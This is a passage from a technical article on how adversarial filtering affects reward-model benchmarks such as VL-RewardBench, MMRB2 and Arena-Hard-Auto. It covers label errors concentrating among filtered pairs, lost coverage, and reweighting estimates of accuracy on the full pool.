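| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 43.0 |
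| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 51.7 |
| R1-Reward | 63.8 | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| VL-MDR | 71.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Pixtral-12B wasn't a filter model either, and it gets only 26% of the hallucination pairs right, far fewer than it would by guessing. This largely rules out the possibility that the 932 pairs are just those on which four weak models happened to guess wrong, because Pixtral would then do about as well on them as on any other pairs. Something in these pairs leads both Pixtral and the filter models to prefer the worse answer.

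Filtering only some categories also affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Li, Wei and colleagues argue that judges fail mainly at basic perception rather than reasoning. Error rates exceeded 67% on pairs about whether an object is present or what it is, but averaged 41.8% on reasoning pairs. The benchmark includes the perception pairs because four models failed on them, but the reasoning pairs weren't filtered this way, so the gap could appear even if models were equally good at both. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, hallucination pairs were easier than reasoning pairs.

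GPT-4o's lead on the reasoning pairs may have a similar explanation. It wrote some of the answers and drafted all the labels. People checked the labels, but they may have been more likely to accept a draft than to overturn it.

### VL-RewardBench scores in 2026

So far, VL-RewardBench has stayed difficult for longer than RewardBench did, as its authors hoped when they chose small filter models. The two specialised reward models in the table have seven billion parameters each and macro averages of about 72%, well above the top score of 62.5% in 2024. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 75.2% for Proxy-GRM, a judge that writes criteria for each question before comparing the answers. VL-MDR scores 73.1% on the same measure.

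Overall accuracies from different papers may not be comparable. R1-Reward's category scores imply that it gets about 77% of all pairs right, but Proxy-GRM's lead over it in *Rationale Matters* implies 71.9%. The macro average is safer to compare.

General-purpose models have also improved. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports a macro average of 68.4% for Molmo2-8B, while its predecessor Molmo-72B, which has nine times as many parameters, scored 43.7% in 2024. None of these 2026 results is for a frontier model, so the best current judges may well score higher.

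Most of the progress has been on the filtered pairs. Proxy-GRM gets 93.1% of the hallucination pairs right, against 72.5% for the best model of 2024. On the unfiltered reasoning pairs, neither R1-Reward nor VL-MDR matches GPT-4o's 70.5% from 2024. One possible reason is that the filter selected for a weakness that small models shared in 2024 and that later training fixed. Another is contamination. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), 326 of the 1,247 pairs in the released version also appear in RLAIF-V's training set. RLAIF-V was one of the sources of the hallucination pairs, so the overlap is probably in that category, where scores have risen most.

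### MMRB2 and newly generated answers

Hu and colleagues used only new answers in MMRB2, which appeared in December 2025. They took most prompts from the test portions of public benchmarks and added some new tasks, such as edits that combine several photos. For each task, 7 to 11 systems produced answers. Some tasks were too hard even for strong models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image often produced the wrong number of images when a prompt asked for a mix of text and pictures. For these tasks, Hu and colleagues also built agents that could write code and call image tools.

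The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. The nine judges filtered pairs only for the first three tasks. Human annotators then compared the answers in about 5,900 of the remaining pairs, with three people comparing each pair, and 3,000 pairs were included in the benchmark.

Hu and colleagues made this last cut after the judges' filter. They removed pairs when the annotators' ratings were more than four points apart on a seven-point scale, when the average rating was close to the middle, or when the vote was tied. So about half the pairs that the judges had found contentious were ones on which people disagreed or had no clear preference. The published counts start with the pairs that reached the annotators, so they don't show what share of pairs the judge filter removed.

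The reasoning pairs did not go through the judges. In each pair, the chosen answer is correct and three annotators found no major error in its reasoning. The rejected answer is wrong in 676 pairs. In the other 324, it is also correct, but all three annotators found major errors in its reasoning.

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average accuracy on MMRB2, at 76.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 72.2%. GPT-4o scores 59.7%. Hu and colleagues report no control with random pairs, so it's unclear how much the filter contributed to the benchmark's difficulty. Other features also make it hard, since the unfiltered reasoning task is the hardest or tied for hardest for 14 of the 15 judges. GPT-4o scores 51.9% on that task, which is close to guessing.

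Many pairs are also harder to judge because both answers come from the same system and so tend to be closer in quality. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro matches human preferences on 79.7% of pairs from different systems but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. A builder who generates new answers can adjust the difficulty without a filter by choosing how many same-system pairs to include, but one who relies on a public pool is limited to the pairs already in it.

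Low scores on MMRB2 and VL-RewardBench also mean different things. The weakest judge on MMRB2, Gemma 3 4B, averages 50.7%, which is about chance. On VL-RewardBench, several models get fewer than 40% of all pairs right. Under the all-fail rule, models similar to the filter models tend to score below 50%, while under the agreement-threshold rule, a weak judge tends to get about as many pairs right as wrong. The same model could therefore score near chance on MMRB2 and below chance on VL-RewardBench.

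### BenchBuilder and selection without failures

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, which selects prompts from public chat data before there are any answers to compare. It selects prompts with features that should make them demanding, rather than prompts on which models fail. BenchBuilder produces tests for chat models, not reward models, but it addresses the same problem, which is that most user prompts are too easy or too vague to tell good models apart.

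Li, Chiang and colleagues used it to make Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts:

1. Remove duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and prompts that aren't in English.
2. Group the remaining prompts by topic, which gives about 4,000 clusters.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt gets one point for each.
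4. Drop prompts with fewer than six points and clusters that average fewer than five. More than 500 clusters remain.
5. Pick 250 of these clusters at random and take two prompts from each, for a total of 500.

Scoring all the prompts cost about $500, and would have cost about $45 with the open model Llama-3-70B. To test a chat model, a judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with an answer from an older version of GPT-4. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

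A prompt's score seems to track how well it separates models. Li, Chiang and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score from zero to seven and found that the lead of stronger models over weaker ones tended to grow with the score. High-scoring clusters of prompts covered subjects such as game development and mathematical proofs, while low-scoring ones included flirty texting strategies. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

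They also ran a control. They applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, another public collection of conversations with chatbots, and compared the resulting 250 prompts with 250 random ones from the same source. They measured how well each set separated models and how closely its results matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena:

| Measure | Selected prompts | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
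| Share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena on which model is better | 88.6% | 36.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 91.5% | 45.5% |

The agreement measure gives a pair of models one point if both rankings confidently separate them in the same order, minus one if both confidently separate them in opposite orders, and zero if either ranking can't separate them confidently. Random prompts separated models fairly well but often ranked them in a different order than people did. Arena-Hard-Auto had a rank correlation of 93.2% with Chatbot Arena. The 98.6% in the paper's abstract is for a version that adjusts both rankings for answer length and formatting.

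This control gives better evidence than VL-RewardBench's that a selection method has made a test more informative, because it checks whether the test agrees more closely with an independent human ranking. Gemini's lower score on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs shows that they are harder, but wrong labels would lower its score too. BenchBuilder could be checked against a human ranking because Chatbot Arena already ranked chat models by human votes, but there is no comparable public vote on reward models. BenchBuilder also doesn't supply labelled answers, so anyone using it to build a preference benchmark would still have to find or generate the answers and decide which is better.

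## Are the surviving pairs hard, or mislabelled?

A model can fail on a preference pair because it misjudges the answers or because the label is wrong. When the label is wrong, a better model fails more often, since it prefers the answer wrongly marked as rejected. A filter that selects failures doesn't separate these cases, so it collects mislabelled pairs along with hard ones.

### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

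Suppose 5% of the labels in a pool of 100,000 pairs are wrong, and a filter keeps 2% of the correctly labelled pairs and 50% of the mislabelled ones. The filtered subset then contains 1,900 correctly labelled pairs and 2,500 mislabelled ones, so the share of mislabelled pairs rises from 5% to about 57%.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general relationship:

θ = πc / f.

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, c is the share of mislabelled items that survive the filter, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the example, θ is 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.044, or about 0.57. Wrong labels are more common among the survivors than in the pool whenever c is greater than f, because the filter then removes a larger share of the correctly labelled items than of the mislabelled ones.

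For preference pairs, this depends on how accurate the filter model is. Suppose it identifies the better answer with probability *q*, whatever the label. It then contradicts a correct label with probability 1 − *q* and a wrong label with probability *q*. The table below applies these probabilities to the same invented pool.

| Filter | Correct pairs kept | Mislabelled pairs kept | Share mislabelled |
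|---|---|---|---|
| One model that guesses | 47,500 | 2,500 | 5% |
| One model, 80% accurate | 19,000 | 4,000 | 17% |
| One model, 95% accurate | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| Four models, each 80% accurate with unrelated errors, all of which must fail | 152 | 2,048 | 93% |

Using a stronger filter model or requiring several models to fail makes the subset less reliable. The last row exaggerates the problem, because real models share weaknesses and fail together on many correctly labelled pairs.

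The calculation also assumes that the filter models don't make the same mistakes as the labeller. If GPT-4 labelled the pool and sometimes chose a longer but worse answer, a filter model that also favours long answers will agree with those labels. The filter will then drop those pairs, so fewer wrong labels will reach the subset.

Wrong labels distort comparisons between the tested models too. If a tested model identifies the better answer with probability *q* on every pair, its expected accuracy is

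q(1 − θ) + (1 − q)θ.

If a fraction θ of the labels is wrong, the gap between two models' scores is 1 − 2θ times what it would be with perfect labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a ten-point gap shrinks to five points. If more than half are wrong, the ranking reverses. On the subset where 57% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 43%, less than the 46% scored by a model that is right 80% of the time.

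### A measurement on relabelled photographs

Guo tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could run a filter and count the wrong labels it kept. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

One ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, disagrees with the label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those images have a wrong label. When Guo kept only the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 1,892 survived, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. By the formula above, the strictest filter kept about 21% of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

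Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so another answer could also be right. Only 11% were the kind a benchmark builder would want, correctly labelled images of a single object that none of the classifiers recognized. To look for label errors directly, Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave to the label. In a set of the lowest-ranked images as large as the set of survivors, 58% had wrong labels. The filter therefore found label errors about as well as a method suited to that purpose.

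Adversarial filtering doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, from which people then selected clear images of single objects. One annotator relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels and found about 10% of the originals wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. Human selection is probably part of the reason.

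ImageNet-Hard excludes 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label. However, when Guo scored models against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by only one point, and the top ten models moved by at most two places in the ranking.

Label errors may be more likely to change model rankings on preference benchmarks than on image classification benchmarks. A weak classifier that misreads an image rarely picks the dataset's wrong label from 1,000 options, but a model that prefers the worse of two answers gets credit every time the label is wrong.

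### What human checks found among filtered items

Phang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in two language datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Each validation item has labels from five crowd-workers, at least three of whom had to agree. The stronger the filter model, the less the workers had agreed on the items that remained after AFLite filtering. Agreement was high on the items that AFLite removed in its first round, regardless of the filter model.

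Stronger filter models didn't consistently leave fewer items, so a stricter cut doesn't fully explain the trend. The trend fits the calculation above, in which a better filter model contradicts more wrong labels and fewer correct ones. But low agreement doesn't show that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the items were difficult enough for careless people to get wrong, ambiguous, or mislabelled. They doubted that combining several filter models would help, since they saw the same trend across the models they tested.

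The human check of VL-RewardBench gives more detail about preference pairs. Of the 3,785 pairs that survived the filter, Li, Wei and colleagues discarded 2,853, or 75%, for one or more of these reasons:

- The chosen answer was worse than the rejected one.
- Both answers were incorrect.
- Both answers were correct and differed only in style, such as length.
- The image was of poor quality or low resolution.
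- The question required expertise beyond graduate level.

Only the first is strictly a wrong label. When the answers differ only in style, there may be no objectively correct label. A question too specialized for a graduate student may be correctly labelled and genuinely difficult. So at most 75% of the pairs the filter kept are mislabelled, and the true share is probably well below that. Still, a builder who had skipped this check would have published a benchmark in which most pairs were unsuitable.

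The final labels are still open to dispute. On a sample of 100 pairs, Li, Wei and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 and averaged 0.70. If the two labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.70 would mean two annotators agreed 85% of the time.

The benchmark's scores suggest that most of the remaining labels are right. If most were wrong, stronger models should score lower than weaker ones, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better than the much weaker Pixtral-12B on the filtered hallucination pairs. This check can't identify which individual pairs are still mislabelled.

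### How reliable are the public labels?

The number of wrong labels that survive filtering also depends on how many the source pool contains. For preference data, researchers often have to estimate this from agreement rates alone, which don't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had three students compare the answers in 400 pairs. GPT-4, which had labelled the dataset, agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time on average and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. The 30% to 40% disagreement is a poor estimate of how many UltraFeedback labels are wrong. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest from three other test sets. The students could also call a tie, so guessing would give 33% agreement rather than 50%. And they agreed with each other only 55% to 58% of the time, slightly less often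 than they agreed with GPT-4.

GPT-4 did seem less reliable on reasoning tasks, for which Cui and colleagues asked an expert to work out the correct answers. The resulting counts of wins, ties and losses closely matched the students' judgements, while GPT-4 recorded fewer ties and more losses for the model under test.

Other studies find that people often disagree about which answer is more helpful. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), a fourth annotator agreed with the label from the first three on 62.7% of 500 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 agreed with it on 60.5%. *RMB* (2024), another reward-model benchmark, reports agreement of 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. A pool of general chat is therefore likely to contain more disputed labels than one about safety.

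In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared public labels with the scores of a separate reward model. The model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two other collections. The researchers suggest that some of the labels were arbitrary or that the answers were almost identical. In HelpSteer, most score differences were close to zero. A fifth collection, all code, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

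A builder who used this reward model as the only filter model would keep the 20% to 30% of pairs on which it disagreed with the labels. Some of those disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, which the builder wants to find. The others would be wrong labels and near-ties.

### Relabelling public votes in WebDevJudge

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, started with public votes and decided to replace the labels. Their source was a dataset from WebDev Arena, where users ask for a web page and vote between versions written by two models. They reduced it as follows:

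| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Original votes | 10,501 |
| Remove repeated requests | 6,730 |
| Remove harmful or unclear requests and those that need little interaction | 2,460 |
| Remove pages that look broken in a screenshot | 1,814 |
| Remove pages that return an error code | 1,713 |
| Take a sample to annotate | 700 |
| Remove harmful or broken cases found during annotation | 654 |

None of these steps depends on whether a judge gets a pair wrong, so the comparison with the original votes gives an idea of how good public labels are before adversarial filtering.

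Li, Zheng and colleagues had reason to distrust the votes because users applied different standards and each pair had only one vote, which nobody had checked. Users could also choose "both bad" as a kind of tie, which could hide cases where one flawed page was clearly better than the other. To test the votes, two experts relabelled 100 pairs after trying out the pages.

The researchers then introduced rubrics, which break each request into yes-or-no tests of the page's appearance, its behaviour in use, and whether it does what the user wanted. They wrote rubrics for 50 pairs by hand and had a language model write others. The table shows the agreement rates.

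| Comparison | Agreement, with ties | Agreement, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and original votes | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators with human-written rubrics | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with model-written rubrics | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Excluding ties, the experts disagreed with the original voters about 23% of the time but with each other only 9% of the time. Differences of taste between experts therefore can't account for most of their disagreement with the voters. If 23% of the labels in the invented pool were wrong, rather than 5%, and a filter kept 2% of the correctly labelled pairs and 50% of the mislabelled ones, 88% of the pairs it kept would be mislabelled.

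However, the experts may not always have been right. For the final benchmark, two experts used model-written rubrics and agreed on 89.7% of a sample. But a rubric can raise agreement just by setting how much a broken button counts against a page, and a visitor might reasonably prefer a beautiful page with a broken button. Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the shared biases of a small group.

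The best model judge, GPT-4.1, still matched the new labels on only 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. At least for this task, the researchers made a hard test by choosing difficult material and labelling it carefully, without selecting pairs that models had got wrong.

### What happens when models train on these pairs

People who build training sets often discard the pairs that a model gets wrong, which is the opposite of adversarial filtering. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Skywork-Reward* when they chose safety data for their first reward models. They started with WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with answers that either comply or refuse. They labelled the refusal as better for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as better for harmless ones.

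The developers concentrated on adversarial prompts, which are written to mislead a model about whether a request is harmful, because an early version of their model already did well on ordinary ones. Training on all of the adversarial pairs reduced the model's general accuracy by more than it improved safety. When they kept only the adversarial pairs that the early version had classified correctly, safety scores improved with almost no loss elsewhere.

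Wrong labels could explain this result. If WildGuardMix wrongly marked a prompt as harmful, the labelling rule would make a needless refusal the chosen answer. The discarded pairs might instead have been correctly labelled but so unusual that training on them made the reward model worse at judging ordinary pairs. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Djuhera and colleagues also kept only pairs whose labels agreed with their reward model, while selecting for well-written prompts and a suitable mix of tasks. Their final dataset was 30% smaller than the best existing one they tested, and chat models trained on it scored higher on average. Since they changed several things at once, cleaner labels alone may not explain the improvement.

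Swapping labels tests this more directly. In 2025, Liu and colleagues discarded about 14 million of their 40 million public pairs. They then swapped the labels on discarded pairs in which people or language models had judged the rejected answer to be better, and added those pairs back to the training data. Their eight-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If the original labels had mostly been right, swapping them would have taught the model to prefer worse answers, so the gain suggests that many of them were wrong.

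### Scoring against the spread of human opinion

Disputed items can be kept. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes on them and testing whether a model can predict how people's opinions divide. They argue that simple accuracy is the wrong measure for these items because it reduces a divided vote to a single correct answer.

Suppose that six out of ten people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model's scores can be converted into a probability *p* that a person prefers A, using the Bradley-Terry formula. One way to compare this with the votes is the cross-entropy,

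−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

where a lower value is better. A model that gives A a probability of 0.62 gets 0.67, while one that gives it 0.98 gets 1.58. Pairwise accuracy counts both as right. It counts a third model, with a probability of 0.45, as wrong, although its cross-entropy of 0.72 is much better than the second model's. On a pair like this, being unsure is closer to the truth than being confident in the majority's choice.

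This kind of scoring needs many votes per pair. If opinion is evenly divided, the share measured from five votes has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, and with 50 votes the error is still about seven points. A judge that outputs only a verdict would also need to output a measure of uncertainty, such as a probability.

New votes can also help identify wrong labels. If nearly everyone agrees with the original label, the pair is probably hard for models but clear to people. If nearly everyone disagrees with it, the label is probably wrong. A divided vote suggests a real difference of opinion, but it can also mean the question is too difficult for the annotators.

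Better tools can help annotators a lot. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators clean three comparable sets of training data, with different help for each. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model trained on their data improved by 0.4 points. When they also had detailed guidelines, and search engines and language models to help check facts and run code, it improved by 3.2 points. For a pair about a fact or a computer program, extra votes from people without such help may mostly measure how many of them mistake the worse answer for the better one.

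## What does a filtered benchmark no longer cover?

A filtered subset may not represent the task its source pool covered, even if every label is correct. A filter only selects pairs, so it can't add anything the pool lacks. It also keeps some kinds of pairs much more often than others, so a skill that makes up half the pool may make up only a tenth of the benchmark.

### What the source pool lacks

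Wang and colleagues describe several gaps in the public collections that preceded HelpSteer3-Preference. Of the general-purpose collections they compared, only Open Assistant, a volunteer project from 2023, included languages other than English. The earliest collections also had simple prompts and answers from weak models. The conversation before the two answers averaged 711 characters in the previous HelpSteer dataset and averages 2,638 in HelpSteer3-Preference, where about a fifth of the pairs are in 13 languages other than English. But the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so a benchmark filtered from it will contain no answers from newer models.

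Builders can also narrow a benchmark's coverage before filtering. For VL-RewardBench, Li, Wei and colleagues used only single-image, single-turn prompts and took only the English pairs from WildVision.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) criticize earlier tests of vision-language judges, including VL-RewardBench, for leaving out expert knowledge and safety. The first criticism is only partly fair to VL-RewardBench, which has questions from MMMU-Pro, a college-level test in many subjects. But VL-RewardBench has no safety category, and a stricter filter or more filter models would not have added one.

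Yasunaga and colleagues also took their prompts from public datasets, but they collected new answers for many of them. For exam questions, they had one model answer each question ten times, then paired a right answer with a wrong one. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, checked the reasoning. The benchmark has 5,211 pairs in six areas, including 508 on social bias and 500 on recognizing hateful memes. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the public release leaves out the hateful-meme pairs, so its only safety pairs are the ones on bias.

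Some gaps concern format rather than topic. *You Only Judge Once* points out that existing multimodal benchmarks only compare two answers at a time. Its own image test uses 240 prompts from real conversations, each answered by eight models ranging from the old LLaVA-7B to GPT-5, and people rank all eight answers. Each ranking contains 28 pairwise comparisons, so the test could also supply 6,720 preference pairs, but a pool with two answers per prompt can't provide a ranking of eight.

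### How a filter changes the mix

Let p(x) be the share of the pool that consists of pairs of type x, and let f(x) be the chance that the filter keeps a pair of that type. Type x then has this share of the filtered subset:

p(x)f(x) / Z.

Z, the sum of p(x)f(x) over all types, is the share of the pool that the filter keeps. Dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to one.

Take an invented pool of 10,000 pairs, half about describing images and half about mathematics. The filter models often misjudge the descriptions but rarely the mathematics:

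| Topic | Pairs in pool | Share of pool | Chance of being kept | Pairs kept | Share of subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 5,000 | 50% | 18% | 900 | 90% |
| Mathematics | 5,000 | 50% | 2% | 100 | 10% |

Here Z is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.10. The new mix depends only on the ratio between the two chances, so a stricter filter that kept 9% of the descriptions and 1% of the mathematics would halve the benchmark but leave the mix at 90 to 10.

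The formula also applies to types within a topic. If the filter models usually detect a wrong colour but not a mention of an object that isn't in the picture, the 900 description pairs will mostly involve objects that aren't there. A benchmark can therefore have the right number of pairs on each topic but test only a narrow part of each topic.

### Estimating accuracy on the whole pool

A model's score on the kept pairs is very weak evidence of its accuracy on the pool. Suppose it gets 40% of the 1,000 kept pairs right. The benchmark doesn't test the other 9,000, so the model's accuracy on the pool could be anywhere from 4%, if it gets all of those wrong, to 94%, if it gets them all right.

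Restoring equal weight to the two topics doesn't solve this. The benchmark's 100 mathematics pairs are ones that the filter models got wrong, and a model may do far better on the 4,900 that the filter discarded.

The solution is to test the model on a random sample of the discarded pairs. If the filter keeps a share *s* of the pool, then

pool accuracy = s × (accuracy on kept pairs) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on discarded pairs).

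Suppose the builder samples 300 discarded pairs and the model gets 285 of them right, or 95%. Its estimated accuracy on the pool is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 89.5%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. A second model that also scores 40% on the kept pairs would tie with the first on the filtered benchmark, but if it got only 70% of the sample right, its estimated pool accuracy would be 67%.

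Another way to do this calculation is to weight each tested pair by one divided by its chance of selection. The 1,000 kept pairs were certain to be included, so each has a weight of 1. Each discarded pair had a 1 in 30 chance, so each sampled one has a weight of 30. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) applies it to testing models. Without these weights, averaging over all 1,300 tested pairs would give the first model 52.7% instead of 89.5%.

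*Active Testing* (2021) uses similar weights to reduce the cost of labelling a test set. It selects items at random, with known probabilities that are higher for informative items, and then corrects for the uneven selection. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) checked such corrections over 1,000 trials. Plain averages of the selected items were biased, while the errors of the weighted estimates averaged about zero.

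Weighting the kept pairs can correct for filtering only if every pair had some chance of being kept. An ordinary adversarial filter gives the discarded pairs no chance, so weighting can't make up for their absence. The weights can also make an estimate noisier, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out, because a few heavily weighted items may have a large effect on the result.

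A builder should check the labels in the sample as carefully as those in the benchmark. VL-RewardBench's annotators needed 65 seconds per pair, so checking 300 pairs at that rate would take about five and a half hours. If the check removes unsuitable pairs, the weights should reflect the estimated number of suitable pairs on each side of the filter.

The random pairs on which Gemini models scored above 95% come close to such a sample. Less than 1% of VL-RewardBench's pool entered the benchmark, so nearly all of these random pairs must be ones that the filter discarded. They were drawn as two sets, one with the benchmark's proportions of each source dataset and one with equal numbers from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the two sets differed by only 0.3 points, so the mix of datasets made little difference.

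Gemini 1.5 Pro led the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by 7.9 points on VL-RewardBench, but the two were within a point of each other on both random sets, and Flash was slightly ahead on one. Li, Wei and colleagues present the wider gap as an advantage because it makes the models easier to tell apart. That helps someone who cares about the hard pairs, but the cheaper Flash would do about as well as a judge of ordinary pairs like those in the pool.

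If the goal is only a smaller test, there are better methods than keeping the items that models get wrong. *EffiEval* (2025) selects items that together cover as many of the capabilities a test measures as possible. It reduced some test sets by up to 95% while largely preserving the correlation with results on the full set.

### What VL-RewardBench covers

Of VL-RewardBench's 1,250 pairs, 749 are about hallucination, 318 about reasoning and 183 about general questions. The large share of hallucination pairs comes from the original pool, which was even less balanced, with 7,165 general pairs and roughly 93,000 hallucination pairs. About 2.6% of the general pairs and 0.8% of the hallucination pairs remained after the filtering and the human check. General pairs therefore rose from about 7% to 20% of the combined total for these two categories.

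The hallucination and general pairs also concentrate on one kind of mistake. During the human check, annotators recorded what was wrong with the rejected answers in 895 pairs:

| Error in the rejected answer | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, such as describing an object that isn't there | 531 | 59.3% |
| Recognition of text, positions, scenes or faces | 184 | 20.6% |
| Attributes, such as colour or size | 69 | 7.7% |
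| Counting | 60 | 6.7% |
| Other | 51 | 5.7% |

There are only 60 counting pairs, so the accuracy of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Li, Wei and colleagues report that counting errors fell by 18.2 percentage points between the smallest and largest Qwen2-VL models they tested, which is about 11 pairs.

The table can't show why counting pairs are rare. The pool may have contained few of them, or the filter models may have judged most of them correctly. Annotators only recorded errors for pairs that survived the filter. Labelling a random sample of the unfiltered pool in the same way would show how common each kind was before filtering.

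Most of the prompts are also short, with half at nine words or fewer and three quarters at 31 or fewer. A typical prompt might ask what is in a picture. A request with several conditions, such as to rewrite a chart's caption for a particular audience in a particular format, would be unusual, so a high score is weak evidence that a judge can handle long instructions.

### What macro-averaging corrects

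VL-RewardBench's macro average gives the 749 hallucination pairs the same total weight as the 183 general ones, so it can differ from overall accuracy by several points. *Learning What Matters* reports that Skywork-VL-Reward, a reward model with seven billion parameters, scores 65.8% on general pairs, 79.8% on hallucination and 60.9% on reasoning. Its overall accuracy is 73.0%, but its macro average is 68.8%, because its best category, hallucination, is also the largest.

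Macro-averaging corrects only for unequal category sizes. Existence errors still dominate the hallucination category, and a category with no pairs, such as safety, still has no effect on the score. Macro-averaging also doesn't undo the selection of difficult pairs within each category, so an average of three category accuracies on mostly filtered pairs doesn't estimate accuracy on a balanced sample of ordinary pairs.

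Weighting the categories equally also makes the score somewhat noisier, since each general pair counts about four times as much as a hallucination pair. For a model that gets half of each category right, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.7 points. A developer who knows that 80% of a product's prompts are general questions could instead weight the categories to match, though the score would then depend mostly on the 183 general pairs.

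### Skills that the filter models already have

Bowman and Dahl argue that this loss of coverage is a basic flaw in adversarial filtering. In their view, a benchmark is valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task, so it has to test the full range of skills the task requires. A filter removes items that its models get right, so it can entirely remove an essential skill that those models have mastered. Bowman and Dahl describe filtering as "mode-seeking" rather than "mass covering", meaning it concentrates on a few kinds of failure instead of covering the whole task.

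The lost coverage matters most when a later model lacks a skill that the filter models had. Suppose all the filter models reliably prefer a refusal to instructions for making a bomb. The filter will discard every such pair. If a developer then trains a reward model on data with few refusals, the model may prefer the instructions. The unfiltered benchmark would detect this failure, but the model's score on the filtered benchmark won't change.

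The usual reply is that a hard test can be used alongside a broad one. A broad test that is close to saturation can't rank the best models, but it can still show that a new model has lost a basic skill. Bowman and Dahl suggest combining frequent tests on a conventional benchmark with occasional adversarial evaluations. However, the evaluations they describe are competitions that measure, for each of several systems, how hard it is to find valid examples that the system gets wrong. This treats the competing models more equally than a fixed set built from one panel's errors does.

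The hard test is worth having as well because it needs fewer items to detect comparable improvements. By the standard-error formula, detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 12 times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%, though both remove a twentieth of the errors. Bowman and Dahl put the factor at about a hundred.

Reporting scores on both a filtered benchmark and a broader, unfiltered one gives a fuller picture of a model. According to *MSRL*, Qwen3-VL-8B scores 51.7% on VL-RewardBench but 73.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, which covers more areas and wasn't built from small models' failures. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model is barely better than guessing.

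The gap between two models can also change. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 72% when Yasunaga and colleagues tested them on Multimodal RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench Gemini's overall accuracy was 67.2% and Claude's was 55.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because they may have used a newer version of Claude, having run it about six months after the version in the VL-RewardBench results came out. But the gap on VL-RewardBench is largest on hallucination pairs, the benchmark's biggest category.

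Phang and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that adversarial filtering is a viable way to build harder tests, provided that the tests still reflect the core task and include diverse examples.

### Clues inherited from the sources

A benchmark can also inherit features that reveal the better answer. Wang and colleagues found two such problems in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, the final result appears inside the formatting command \boxed{} in the chosen answers and after the words "# Answer" in the rejected ones, so a reward model could get these pairs right from the format alone. GPT-4 also determined which answer was better for some of the Chat Hard prompts, which may give an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

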